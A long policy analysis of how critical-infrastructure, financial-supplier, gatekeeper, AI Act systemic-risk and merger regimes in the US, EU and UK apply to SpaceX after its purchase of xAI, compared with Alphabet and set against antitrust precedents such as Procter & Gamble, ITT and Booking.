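The definition of critical infrastructure is broad enough to cover a cloud service or a satellite network. Neither space nor AI has its own sector, so satellites fall under communications and cloud services under information technology. In testimony to Congress, Montgomery (2026), a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, treated data centers, telecommunications and space systems as a single problem and urged lawmakers to strengthen CISA's work with their owners. An AI model would probably count only once it became part of something vital, such as the software that runs a power grid.

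Listed companies have no new legal duties and face no penalties. The government uses the list to decide whom to help first and where to apply its existing rules. *New White House Policy Previews Increased Cybersecurity Oversight and Regulation*, a law firm's client alert, predicted that listed companies would get priority for threat information and probably more attention from regulators. *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (Biden, 2024) said that voluntary measures had reduced risk but that "more must be done". It told agencies to set minimum requirements under their existing powers and to propose new laws where those powers fell short. The memorandum binds the agencies, and a company has to comply with their requirements only if one of them already has authority over it.

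### Its status in late 2026

The second Trump administration has neither revoked NSM-22 nor clearly adopted it. In March 2025 it ended the legal framework that had let companies and officials discuss infrastructure confidentially, and Executive Order 14239 shifted responsibility toward the states and ordered a review of existing policy. A national resilience strategy based on that order followed in June 2026, according to Mary Scott Nabers' *White House plan targets stronger infrastructure, disaster preparedness* (2026). It directs resources to the most significant risks instead of preparing for every possible threat. *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026) reports that in July the Department of Homeland Security proposed a replacement for the confidential talks.

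Bureaucracy Times' *The Directive That Vanished While Everyone Kept Filing the Paperwork* (2026) quotes a footnote in which Congress's auditors say that in August 2026 the memorandum "was under review" and no longer on the White House's website. Each new administration replaces the whole website, so the review matters more than the missing page that the blog emphasizes.

CISA has chosen about 100 companies for talks about hardening their systems, according to *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026). A government working group first listed companies whose functions matter most to the economy, public health and safety, and defense. CISA then checked this list against five to six years of intelligence about what foreign hackers seemed to value, and began with companies that appeared in both. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, said that talks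 with a port operator would also have to include the port's energy and telecommunications suppliers.

Officials have not called these companies the Systemically Important Entities, although the first step closely resembles the 2024 definition. The second step makes sense for an agency with limited staff whose main concern is cyberattacks. But it would miss a company that hackers ignored but was running out of money, or one whose rockets all shared a defective valve. Starks describes discussions and assessments, including of how a company would isolate its systems and recover, but no obligation to act on the results.

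### EU oversight of suppliers to finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, has applied since January 2025. It covers banks, insurers, investment firms, crypto companies and other financial firms, as well as the technology companies that serve them. Any outside supplier of cloud computing, software, data analysis or network infrastructure can qualify for designation, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. Three EU authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, decide jointly which suppliers are critical. They weigh four criteria:

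- how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services
- how important the financial firms that use it are
- how far those firms rely on it for critical or important functions
- how hard it would be to replace.

Every financial firm must keep a register of its technology contracts. The authorities began by collecting these registers, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. They then assessed which suppliers were critical and gave those suppliers a chance to object. Customers' records are much better evidence of dependence than a supplier's market value or spending, but they would have been hard to gather in a few months if the law had not already required them.

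The first list, published on November 18, 2025, named 19 providers. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* mentions Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* adds Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. The list also included IBM, Bloomberg, the data center company Equinix and several consulting firms. SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it.

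One of the three authorities serves as Lead Overseer for each designated supplier and examines how the supplier manages technology risk. The overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, such as better backups or limits on subcontracting. A supplier based outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation, or European financial firms will no longer be allowed to use it.

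The fines are modest. A supplier that withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report what it has done about a recommendation can be fined up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day of delay, for at most six months. Based on SpaceX's annualized revenue of about $58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a fine could reach $1.6 million a day, or about $290 million over six months, which is less than two days of the group's capital spending.

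The overseer cannot fine a supplier simply for rejecting a recommendation. The supplier has 60 days to accept it or explain its refusal. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. That would be a serious threat to a small supplier, but it is hard to believe in Amazon's case. Banks would need months to move their systems, and cutting them off sooner would cause the disruption DORA is supposed to prevent.

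DORA can cover AI models as well as cloud services. Shelby (2026) points out in *The AI Resilience Gap* that an AI system supporting a financial service counts as information and communications technology like any other. Network operators also qualify, as Deutsche Telekom's designation shows, so Starlink, unlike rockets, could be designated if enough banks came to depend on it.

SpaceX might also qualify through its data centers, because the authorities must count indirect reliance through subcontractors. If many banks used Claude for critical work and Claude ran largely on chips rented from SpaceX, SpaceX could be critical to European finance without a contract with any bank. This would be difficult to prove, because a bank may buy Claude through Amazon's cloud and not know which data center processes its requests.

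When a supplier belongs to a group, the authorities consider all of the group's technology services together, so a conglomerate cannot avoid designation by dividing its cloud business among several subsidiaries. But the authorities do not count the group's other businesses, however closely the finances are linked.

### The UK's critical third parties

Britain's regime has the same purpose, but a government ministry chooses the companies. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury may designate a supplier if it believes that failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the services are and how many financial firms use them, consult the regulators, and let the company respond. The inclusion of confidence makes the test fairly broad, since an outage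 that stopped people from seeing their bank balances for a day might frighten them without making any bank insolvent.

The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority published joint rules for designated companies in November 2024. Each company must map the people, technology and subcontractors behind its important services, test how it would cope with severe disruption, report serious incidents, and assess itself every year. It must also prepare for its services to end, including how it would help customers move elsewhere and return their data.

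The regulators can order a designated company to act, commission an independent review at its expense, and publicly censure it. They can also restrict or ban it from supplying financial firms, but this power has the same weakness as the EU's last resort. The law gives them no power to fine the company.

The Treasury has been slow to use the regime. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had designated no one in the year since the rules took effect, and urged it to designate major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of 2026. In July Shelby still wrote only that commentators expected such designations. The European authorities published their list ten months after DORA took effect. They were required to publish one, whereas under British law the Treasury "may" designate suppliers but does not have to. If a new AI law gave officials the same discretion,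 they could go years without designating anyone.

In a survey Shelby cites, about three quarters of British financial firms were already using AI by late 2024, and foundation models (general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT) accounted for about a sixth of the uses. Shelby argues that regulators' usual resilience tests would miss some AI failures because they mostly measure how long a service is down, and a model can keep answering promptly while its answers get worse. In one of his examples, a bank's credit model scores every application on time but becomes less accurate as the bank takes on a new kind of customer, which triggers no alarm because the service never stops.

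He recommends that firms set limits for accuracy as well as downtime, and rehearse a fallback for each important AI system. That seems right. The regulator of a designated model developer would also need to know about changes to the model as well as outages, because a faulty update could harm thousands of customers at once without interrupting service.

### Gatekeepers

The EU's Digital Markets Act concerns the power of large platforms over the businesses that use them. A company is a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the EU market, runs an important gateway between businesses and consumers, and has an entrenched position. The European Commission, the EU's executive, presumes that a company meets these criteria if it passes two tests. First, it must have had at least €7.5 billion of EU revenue in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in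 the last year. Second, one of its services must have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the European Commission can designate a company as a gatekeeper only for services on a list of "core platform services", which includes search engines, social networks, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. Internet access and rocket launches are not on the list. Starlink's internet service therefore could not make SpaceX a gatekeeper, even if it became the only connection for half of rural Europe.

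The European Commission has designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. They may not favor their own products in rankings or combine people's data across services without consent, and they must let users take their data elsewhere. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide revenue, or 20% for repeated violations, and the Commission can order a persistent offender to sell businesses. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million.

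In October 2024 the European Commission decided not to designate X under the Digital Markets Act, because the social network was not an important gateway for businesses to reach customers. SpaceX's ownership has not obviously changed that. Grok might count as a virtual assistant, but about 38% of the 117 million people who use its features would have to be in the EU for it to meet the Act's threshold of 45 million users there.

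The user thresholds do not work well for clouds either. A bank that runs its app on Amazon's cloud counts as one business user even if millions of people rely on the app, and those people do not have accounts with Amazon. In November 2025, on the day the financial authorities published their DORA list, the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should be gatekeepers despite falling short of the thresholds. Gatekeeper duties could make it easier for customers to switch providers, which would reduce dependence on these clouds, but the Digital Markets Act does not require a gatekeeper to have a backup data center.

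### AI models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act borrows the term "systemic risk" from financial regulation but applies it to individual models. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, because of a model's reach or its possible harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, and the harm must be able to spread widely through products built on the model.

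The European Commission presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations, considering factors such as its number of users.

Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to impose fines a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For SpaceX, 3% of annualized third-quarter revenue would be about $1.75 billion, roughly six times the maximum total penalty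 under DORA. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

xAI's Grok almost certainly counts as a model with systemic risk under EU rules. In 2025 xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, and that chapter applies only to developers of such models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, and Meta refused to sign.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the compute threshold may miss a small model built deeply into critical infrastructure. They note that research on systemic risk in finance examines how firms affect one another, while the AI Act focuses on the properties of a single model. The Commission's power to consider user numbers partly addresses these concerns, but they think its criteria remain too closely tied to the most advanced models.

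One proposal is to look for systemic risk at four levels: one widely used model, several models that fail together, a model built into a platform, and a model built into an institution such as a court or bank. The proposal's example of the third is Grok producing sexual images of people without their consent and X spreading them. Together, the two products did harm that neither could have done as easily alone, a rare case of a danger that came directly from common ownership.

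The EU's Digital Services Act covers that combination better, in their view. It applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, and requires them to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, elections and public health. But it would not help a hospital that lost its connection in a Starlink outage.

### How the five regimes apply to SpaceX and Alphabet

Alphabet is a useful comparison with SpaceX because it develops Gemini, owns one of the largest clouds and already has several of these labels.

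| Regime | What the test measures | Strongest sanction | SpaceX | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Systemically Important Entities | National harm if infrastructure stops working | None | Probably listed, for launches and satellites, but the list is secret | Probably listed, for Google Cloud, but the list is secret |
| EU critical technology suppliers (DORA) | Financial firms' dependence on a technology supplier | Regulators can tell financial firms to stop using the service | Not on the November 2025 list; Starlink or the data centers could qualify later | Google Cloud is on the list |
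| UK critical third parties | Threat to the UK financial system or confidence in it | Ban on supplying financial firms | Could qualify if financial firms came to depend on it | Google Cloud is a likely candidate |
| EU gatekeepers | Power over businesses' access to consumers | Fines of up to 20% of revenue; forced sale of businesses | The Commission examined X and did not designate it | Designated for Search, Android, YouTube and other services, but not for its cloud |
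| EU models with systemic risk | Capability of an AI model | Fines of up to 3% of revenue; withdrawal of the model | Covers Grok | Covers Gemini |

Alphabet faces binding duties under three of the regimes, while SpaceX faces them only under the AI Act. Yet NASA and the US military would have more trouble replacing SpaceX's rockets than most people would have replacing Gemini. The toughest sanctions apply to market power and model capability, while the only regime in the table that covers rockets, the American list, imposes no duties. SpaceX needs federal licenses for its launches and radio frequencies, but those are separate from designation.

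The EU and UK supplier regimes are the best models for preventing interruptions because they start from what customers use. Their main limitation is that the customers are all financial firms. A legislature could require hospitals, utilities and emergency services to keep similar registers of their suppliers, and a regulator could then find the suppliers that many of them share. This would cover Starlink wherever a clinic or rescue service has no other connection. The registers would cost money, and a small rural clinic would need a much simpler form than a bank's.

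Even a broader version would not cover the group's finances. Suppose SpaceX put off replacing Starlink satellites to pay for idle AI chips. If Starlink were designated, a European overseer could ask how it planned to maintain its service and recommend that it launch more satellites. The overseer could not require SpaceX to hold more capital, limit what the AI unit borrowed, or keep Starlink's cash inside Starlink. The Commission could order tests of Grok at the same time without having any reason to look at the satellites. Nobody would be responsible for judging whether the group could afford both the satellites and the chips.

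None of the five requires a company to plan for its own bankruptcy. The British rule on ending services comes closest, but it covers only services to financial firms and does not say who would pay the engineers while customers moved to another provider. DORA leaves some of the planning to customers, which must have exit plans for important services and consider how insolvency law would affect their contracts. A large bank has lawyers who can do this, but a ship's captain with a Starlink terminal does not and would depend on the bankruptcy court to keep the satellites running.

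## What merger law can do about conglomerates

The Dodd-Frank Act and the supplier regimes apply to companies that others already depend on. Merger law lets governments intervene earlier, when one company buys another. In the United States, section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids an acquisition whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" in any market. That effect is easiest to prove when a company buys a competitor. SpaceX and xAI did not compete, so a challenge to their merger would have needed one of the less direct arguments that courts have considered for conglomerate mergers.

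### How a conglomerate merger could harm competition

Antitrust lawyers call an explanation of how a merger would hurt competition a "theory of harm". Five of them can apply to conglomerates:

- **Reciprocal dealing:** the group buys from a supplier on the understanding that the supplier will buy from another of its units.
- **Entrenchment by a rich parent:** a market leader gets an owner with so much money that smaller rivals stop competing hard and newcomers stay away.
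- **Loss of a potential entrant:** the buyer would otherwise have entered the market itself and competed with the company it bought.
- **Tying and bundling:** the group sells one product only together with another, or gives a discount to customers who take both.
- **Control of an input:** the group owns something its rivals need, and refuses to sell it to them or charges them more.

The theory of harm from control of an input strictly concerns vertical mergers, but it also matters for conglomerates because their units can start supplying one another later. SpaceX's plan for orbital data centers would make its rocket business a supplier to its AI business.

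### The American cases

Consolidated Foods owned food processing plants and grocery stores. In 1951 it bought Gentry, which made dehydrated onion and garlic. Many of Consolidated's suppliers used these ingredients, and Consolidated encouraged them to buy from Gentry. In *FTC v. Consolidated Foods* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's order requiring Consolidated to sell Gentry. Justice William Douglas reasoned that suppliers would favor Gentry to keep Consolidated's business, even if a competitor offered a better product or price.

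The evidence of actual harm was mixed. After the merger, Gentry's share of dehydrated onion sales rose from 28% to 35%, but its share of garlic sales fell from 51% to 39%. The Court held that the government had to show only that reciprocal dealing would probably reduce competition.

In *FTC v. Procter & Gamble* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled against Procter's purchase of Clorox. Procter was one of the country's largest advertisers, and Clorox sold nearly half of all household liquid bleach. Brands of liquid bleach are chemically identical, so advertising largely decides which one people buy. The Court expected smaller bleach makers to compete less aggressively for fear of provoking Procter, and newcomers to stay away because they could not match its budget. It also found that the merger removed a likely competitor, because Procter was the company most likely to have launched a new bleach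 of its own. Procter could have advertised Clorox more cheaply, but the Court said that such savings could not excuse an illegal merger.

The government seldom lost merger cases in these years. PYMNTS's *Two Bridges Too Far* quotes Justice Potter Stewart's complaint that the only consistency he could find in the Court's section 7 decisions was that "the Government always wins". The Justice Department's first merger guidelines, published in 1968, covered reciprocal dealing, entrenchment and potential entrants.

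In 1969 the Justice Department challenged three acquisitions by International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT), which had bought dozens of unrelated businesses. The three companies were Hartford Fire Insurance, the sprinkler maker Grinnell, and Canteen, a vending and catering company. The department argued, among other things, that Hartford could steer the businesses it insured toward Grinnell's sprinklers.

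The department also argued that the wave of conglomerate mergers was concentrating too much of the economy in a few companies. The judge in the Grinnell case replied that section 7 covered only competition in particular markets, and that Congress would have to change the law if it wanted to stop concentration in general. The department lost both cases that went to trial and settled all three in 1971, so the Supreme Court never ruled on its arguments. ITT kept Hartford but agreed to sell several other businesses, including Canteen and the car rental company Avis. The Grinnell ruling matters for AI conglomerates because the worry that one person controls too many important businesses is much like the argument the judge rejected.

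American enforcers then largely gave up on conglomerate cases. In 1974 the Supreme Court made it harder to prove the loss of a potential entrant. Legal scholars such as Robert Bork argued that the entrenchment theory punished companies for becoming more efficient, since cheaper advertising for Clorox would hurt its rivals but not necessarily its customers. They also thought reciprocal dealing was often a disguised discount. Meanwhile, many conglomerates performed badly, and investors broke some of them up without government help. By 1982 the Justice Department had dropped reciprocal dealing and entrenchment from its guidelines, though the guidelines still covered potential entrants.

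### Europe's stricter approach

The European Commission kept using these theories. In 2001 it blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, a maker of aircraft electronics, after the US Justice Department had cleared the deal with minor conditions. The Commission expected GE to offer engines and electronics as a cheaper package that rivals with narrower product ranges could not match. GE's aircraft leasing business could also have ordered planes fitted with Honeywell equipment. The Commission accepted that airlines might pay less at first, but feared that GE's competitors would weaken over time and prices would then rise.

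Later that year the Commission blocked a deal between Tetra Laval, the dominant maker of drinks cartons, and Sidel, a leading maker of plastic-bottle machines. The Commission predicted that Tetra would press its carton customers to use Sidel's machines when they switched to plastic. The EU's courts overturned the decision. In its final ruling in 2005, the Court of Justice said that the chains of cause and effect in such cases were "dimly discernible, uncertain and difficult to establish", so the Commission needed especially good evidence. Judges would check that its facts were accurate, reliable and complete, and that they supported its conclusions.

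Ten months later, a lower EU court decided GE's appeal under the same standard. It upheld the ban because GE and Honeywell competed directly in a few products, but it rejected the Commission's reasoning about packages and leasing. Both rulings suggested that the Commission had to show that the behavior it predicted from a conglomerate was likely and would be profitable.

The most important case since then involved Booking, the hotel reservation company, which agreed in 2021 to buy eTraveli, a flight booking company, for about €1.63 billion. The Commission found that Booking had close to 70% of online hotel bookings through travel agencies in its market, according to the law firm Weil (2026). Many travelers choose a flight before a hotel, so eTraveli would have sent Booking more hotel customers. More customers attract more hotels, which in turn attract more customers. The Commission blocked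 the deal in 2023, though the British and American authorities had cleared it. The Commission had never blocked a merger solely over this kind of "ecosystem" concern.

In September 2026 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, upheld the ban on Booking's acquisition of Etraveli. The ruling, summarized in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court upholds the prohibition of Booking’s acquisition of Etraveli Group* (2026), makes conglomerate mergers easier to block. The Court accepted the concern that a company could use a business without market power (flights) to strengthen a dominant position elsewhere (hotels). The usual worry is the reverse, that a company will use its power in one market to win another.

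The judges found that the Commission had miscalculated the effect on Booking's hotel share, which might have grown by only a few tenths of a percent. But they ruled that the Commission could rely on other evidence, and that it was enough to show the merger would preserve the existing low level of competition, even if it didn't make competition worse. Booking said it might appeal, according to a Reuters report in Euronext's *Booking loses court fight against EU veto eTraveli deal*.

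Weil concludes that even a very small acquisition by a dominant company could now be at risk. That seems right for companies that resemble Booking, but the Court relied on several facts that don't apply to many conglomerates. Booking was far ahead of its competitors, its market had strong network effects, and flights were one of the few ways to reach hotel customers that it did not already dominate.

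### The guidelines in late 2026

In their merger guidelines of December 2023, the US authorities revived the entrenchment theory, under which a merger may be illegal if it strengthens a dominant position or extends it into another market. *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (Quillian and Nabili, 2025) describes the theory as "long-abandoned". Earlier that year, the FTC had tried a similar argument against the drug company Amgen's purchase of Horizon because it feared the deal would lead to bundled discounts. Amgen settled by promising not to bundle certain drugs.

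The second Trump administration kept the guidelines. In February 2025 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told staff that the guidelines mostly restated earlier versions and existing case law. The section on entrenchment does restate case law from the 1960s, but it does not restate the versions just before 2023. The guidelines still shaped American merger reviews in July 2026, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). But they do not bind courts, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) points out, and a judge could reject the entrenchment theory, which enforcers had hardly used for forty years.

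On December 7, 2026, the EU adopted new guidelines for mergers notified from January 1, 2027. They replace separate documents from 2004 and 2008. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) reports that the new guidelines give more weight to innovation, investment and resilience. A draft from April recognized entrenchment as a separate theory of harm. It also removed a provision treating conglomerate and vertical mergers as generally safe when the companies' market shares were below 30%, according to Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU’s draft merger guidelines*. Weil's *Scale On Up* (2026) predicted few changes before the final version.

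The draft was also more favorable to large companies in some respects. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026) explains that the Commission would consider the benefits of scale but tighten the rules for buyers that were already dominant. Outright bans will probably stay rare. The Commission has approved more than 99% of the mergers it reviewed over the past ten years, 95% of them without conditions.

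### Whether anyone reviewed SpaceX's purchase of xAI

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must normally notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait 30 days. In 2026 this applies to any deal worth more than $535.5 million, unless an exemption covers it. SpaceX's purchase of xAI was worth far more than that, but it was probably exempt.

The exemption covers deals in which the buyer and the seller are legally the same "person". Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which governs these notifications, a person includes the individual or company at the top of a group and everything they control. Controlling a corporation means holding at least 50% of its voting securities or having a contractual right to choose at least half of its directors. Consilium Law explains that if Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, their merger only moved a business from one part of his holdings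 to another and did not require notification.

Two facts suggest that he did. SpaceX's accounts treat the two companies as having been under common control. The accounting test differs from the antitrust test, but both depend mainly on votes. FTC records list Musk personally as the buyer of Mesh Optical Technologies in June 2026, according to PYMNTS. That is how a purchase by SpaceX would appear if Musk counted as SpaceX's ultimate parent.

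The xAI deal also closed sooner than the usual waiting period would have allowed. Musk announced it on February 2, and SpaceX owned xAI before the end of the month. The companies could have filed earlier or asked the agencies to shorten the wait, and such filings are generally confidential, so outsiders cannot rule out a review. Still, it is most likely that the companies relied on the exemption and nobody examined the merger in advance.

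A much smaller transaction did go through the process. In March 2026, Tesla received the clearance it needed to convert its stake in xAI into SpaceX shares, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Secures Stake in SpaceX Following Merger with xAI* (2026). The exemption did not apply because Musk holds far less than half of Tesla's votes. The FTC could therefore review Tesla's minority investment, but probably not the merger that made the conversion necessary.

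Albergotti thinks SpaceX bought xAI before going public to avoid more regulatory scrutiny. That may be true of shareholder lawsuits and disclosure rules, but it is less convincing for antitrust, because Musk kept most of the votes after the listing and could probably have used the same exemption later. The EU has a similar gap, because the Commission reviews deals that bring a lasting change of control, and a transfer between two companies with the same controlling owner normally does not bring one.

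An exemption from notification does not make a merger legal. The federal agencies can investigate a deal they never reviewed, and have no deadline for doing so. State attorneys general and private companies can also sue. But a merger is difficult to undo after the businesses have combined. The FTC sued Facebook over its 2012 purchase of Instagram and its 2014 purchase of WhatsApp, lost at trial in November 2025, and has appealed.

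Common control would also give SpaceX a good defense in court. Its lawyers could argue that Musk already directed both companies, so the merger did not change how they would treat competitors. This argument is only partly convincing, because SpaceX had shareholders before the merger who owned no part of xAI, and they could have objected if Musk turned away a profitable launch customer to help his AI company. Now that SpaceX owns xAI, its shareholders might gain from the same decision.

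### Rockets and orbital data centers

The best argument against the merger is that SpaceX could use its lead in rocket launches to dominate AI as well. If computing in orbit became cheaper than on the ground, every AI developer would want rockets. The commentator Matthew Yglesias made this argument in Slow Boring's *Don’t let Elon Musk monopolize space compute* about a week after the announcement, when SpaceX was asking the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites, to approve up to a million satellites that would work as data centers.

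Yglesias wanted the government to block the merger or, failing that, to make SpaceX launch everyone's satellites on equal terms. He doubted that orbital data centers would work soon and did not consider launch a natural monopoly. He worried that SpaceX might turn a temporary lead in rockets into a lasting one in AI.

Some of his readers objected that there was no market to monopolize yet, and that no other AI company wanted to put data centers in space. The second objection is wrong, because Google has announced plans to test its AI chips on two satellites, and a startup called Starcloud sent an Nvidia chip into orbit in November 2025. Starcloud's satellite flew on a SpaceX rocket, which shows that rivals can buy launches from SpaceX today and may need to.

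A regulator would have to ask whether SpaceX could refuse to launch for rival AI developers, and whether it would profit from doing so. It probably could do serious harm, at least for a few years, since few other rockets could carry thousands of heavy satellites at a similar price. But a refusal pays only under this condition:

Share of the rival's customers SpaceX would win × profit on serving all of them > profit SpaceX gives up on the launch

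Suppose that SpaceX makes a $40 million profit on a launch for a rival, and that the satellites on board would bring the rival $400 million in sales. If SpaceX's AI unit kept a quarter of any sales it took over as profit, taking all of them would earn it $100 million. SpaceX would therefore need to take more than 40% of those sales to gain from refusing the launch. That is unlikely while customers can turn to the large data centers that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have on the ground. It would be much more likely if orbital computing were far cheaper and nobody else could launch enough of it.

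SpaceX's behavior has been reassuring so far. It has launched satellites for OneWeb and Amazon, which compete with Starlink, and since the merger it has rented computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with Grok. But SpaceX could still put rivals at a disadvantage while selling to them. It could give its own satellites the earliest launch dates, or charge competitors a high price while its AI unit paid only the cost of the rocket. These practices would be harder to detect than a refusal to sell.

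AI companies can protect themselves to some extent. Amazon, OpenAI and Nvidia invested in Blue Origin this year, which should help it become a stronger alternative. If it does, a regulator would have less reason to worry, although a small AI developer can't buy into a rocket company.

The *Booking* ruling suggests another version of the argument, in which AI helps SpaceX protect its position in launch. Hundreds of thousands of data center satellites would guarantee SpaceX a huge number of flights. It could spread its costs over them and improve its rockets faster than a competitor without such a customer. As with Booking, the business being added would strengthen one that already dominates. But the comparison is imperfect, because a rocket does not become more attractive to customers when others use it. A court might also see cheaper launches as a result that competition should produce.

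### Starlink, X and the other theories

Starlink gives SpaceX less power over rival AI developers than its rockets do. Most people who use Claude or ChatGPT connect through fiber, cable or mobile networks. In remote areas, however, SpaceX could include Grok in a Starlink subscription or slow down competing services. EU law requires internet providers to treat traffic equally, whereas a US court struck down the federal rule in January 2025. Bundling might make Grok the default assistant in some villages, but hardly in a national market.

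Access to X's data is a more immediate concern, but this merger did not create it. In June 2025, a few months after xAI bought it and well before SpaceX was involved, X changed its terms to stop developers from using its posts to train AI models. Other developers have kept up with or overtaken Grok without free access to X, so the posts are probably useful but not essential. They are most valuable for answering questions about breaking news, which competitors might find harder without them.

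SpaceX had far more money than xAI, as the rich-parent theory requires, but xAI was trying to catch up with richer competitors, whereas Clorox was already the market leader when Procter bought it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes the merger as an attempt to catch up. More money for a struggling challenger usually increases competition.

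Reciprocal dealing is possible because SpaceX buys enormous quantities of chips and could ask suppliers to use Grok or Starlink in return. SpaceX would have little power over Nvidia while chips are scarce, but a smaller supplier might agree. The weakest theory of harm is that the merger removed a potential entrant. SpaceX was unlikely to build its own frontier model while its chief executive owned a company that was already building them, and xAI was not going to build rockets.

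### The case for the merger

Supporters of the deal think orbital data centers will require the builders of rockets, satellites and AI models to coordinate closely. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, SpaceX expects data centers on the ground to run short of power, land and cooling. Satellites could get almost continuous sunlight without using local electricity supplies. A single owner could design the chips, satellites and rockets to fit one another, and its AI unit would not have to pay a profit margin on each launch.

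The savings depend on much cheaper launches. Albergotti puts the cost of reaching orbit on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy at about $1,400 per kilogram, down from $54,000 on the Space Shuttle. He estimates that orbital data centers would become feasible at about $200, a further drop of 86%. Cooling chips in a vacuum is also difficult, and replacing broken ones might require robots.

A court would ask whether SpaceX needed to own xAI to achieve this. The two companies could have signed a long-term launch contract, as other satellite operators do. Joint ownership might still work better for a project this uncertain, because no contract can cover every design change over ten years. In Europe, SpaceX would also have to show that the savings would reach the customers the merger might harm. Booking failed partly because lower costs for flights would not have made up for weaker competition in hotels.

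Yglesias goes too far in arguing that the merger had no rationale apart from harming competition. xAI needed money, and SpaceX could borrow it more cheaply. That was a good reason for Musk and xAI's investors to want the deal, though it did nothing for SpaceX's launch customers.

A US court would probably not have blocked the merger in February 2026. The theory about launches is plausible, but it depends on a market that barely existed. Regulators could reasonably have asked SpaceX to promise equal access to its rockets in return for approval, but if the exemption applied, they never had the usual opportunity.

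### A merger with Tesla

A combination of SpaceX and Tesla would almost certainly have needed approval in several jurisdictions, because Musk does not control enough of Tesla's votes to qualify for the common-control exemption. The talks failed, so no authority had to rule on it.

The European Commission would very likely have reviewed a merger of Tesla and SpaceX, according to *Musk was asked why Tesla and SpaceX are still separate companies* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chinese approval would probably have been harder to get, because SpaceX works for the US military and Tesla has a large business in China, according to *SpaceX-Tesla merger may need a 20% premium and EU and China clearance* (Dina, 2026). Texas might also have intervened. *Texas’ Next Attorney General Vows “Tremendous Scrutiny” of a Tesla–SpaceX Merger* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the state's next attorney general promised "tremendous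 scrutiny" and could have relied on a 1983 state antitrust law.

In *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny* (Gold, 2026), a former Justice Department official said the antitrust risk was real, although American regulators usually think vertical mergers make supply chains more efficient. As an example, the official said that reserving Starlink's technology for Tesla cars could harm other makers of electric or self-driving cars (relayed in Sina Finance's *美媒：SpaceX与特斯拉的合并或面临反垄断审查*, 2026). That would matter only if cars came to need satellite connections. Most now use mobile networks, and SpaceX would lose sales by turning other carmakers away.

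After *Booking*, the Commission might have been more interested in how Tesla could help Starlink. Every new Tesla could come with a Starlink subscription, giving SpaceX millions of customers that other satellite networks could not easily reach. The remaining theories are weaker. Tesla designs chips and trains AI for cars and robots, so it might one day compete with Grok, but it already offers Grok in its cars and had invested in xAI.

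Politics could have mattered as much as the law. Sina Finance notes that the outcome would have depended on whether officials aligned with President Trump were willing to confront Musk, a major Republican donor. There is a precedent in the ITT cases, where President Nixon privately ordered the Justice Department to drop one of its appeals in 1971 before relenting.

### What merger review leaves out

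Even a strict merger authority would address only some of the worries about AI conglomerates, because it looks for lost competition in particular markets. Musk's control of rockets, satellites, a social network and an AI model might be dangerous even if each of those markets had several strong competitors. The ruling on Grinnell suggests that American courts would not block a merger because of that danger.

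Merger review also relies on a forecast made at one moment. In February 2026, nobody outside the companies could have known that Anthropic would agree three months later to rent computing capacity from SpaceX. That contract made SpaceX much more important to a competing AI developer, and it wasn't a merger. Officials could reopen the xAI deal, but the case against Facebook shows how hard it is to prove harm years later.

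Merger law does not cover internal growth. SpaceX developed Falcon and Starlink itself, and Amazon is building its own satellite network. If Musk had started xAI as a department of SpaceX in 2023, the group might own much the same businesses today without an acquisition for regulators to review. American monopoly law does cover companies that grew on their own, but only if they gain or keep monopoly power by unfair means.

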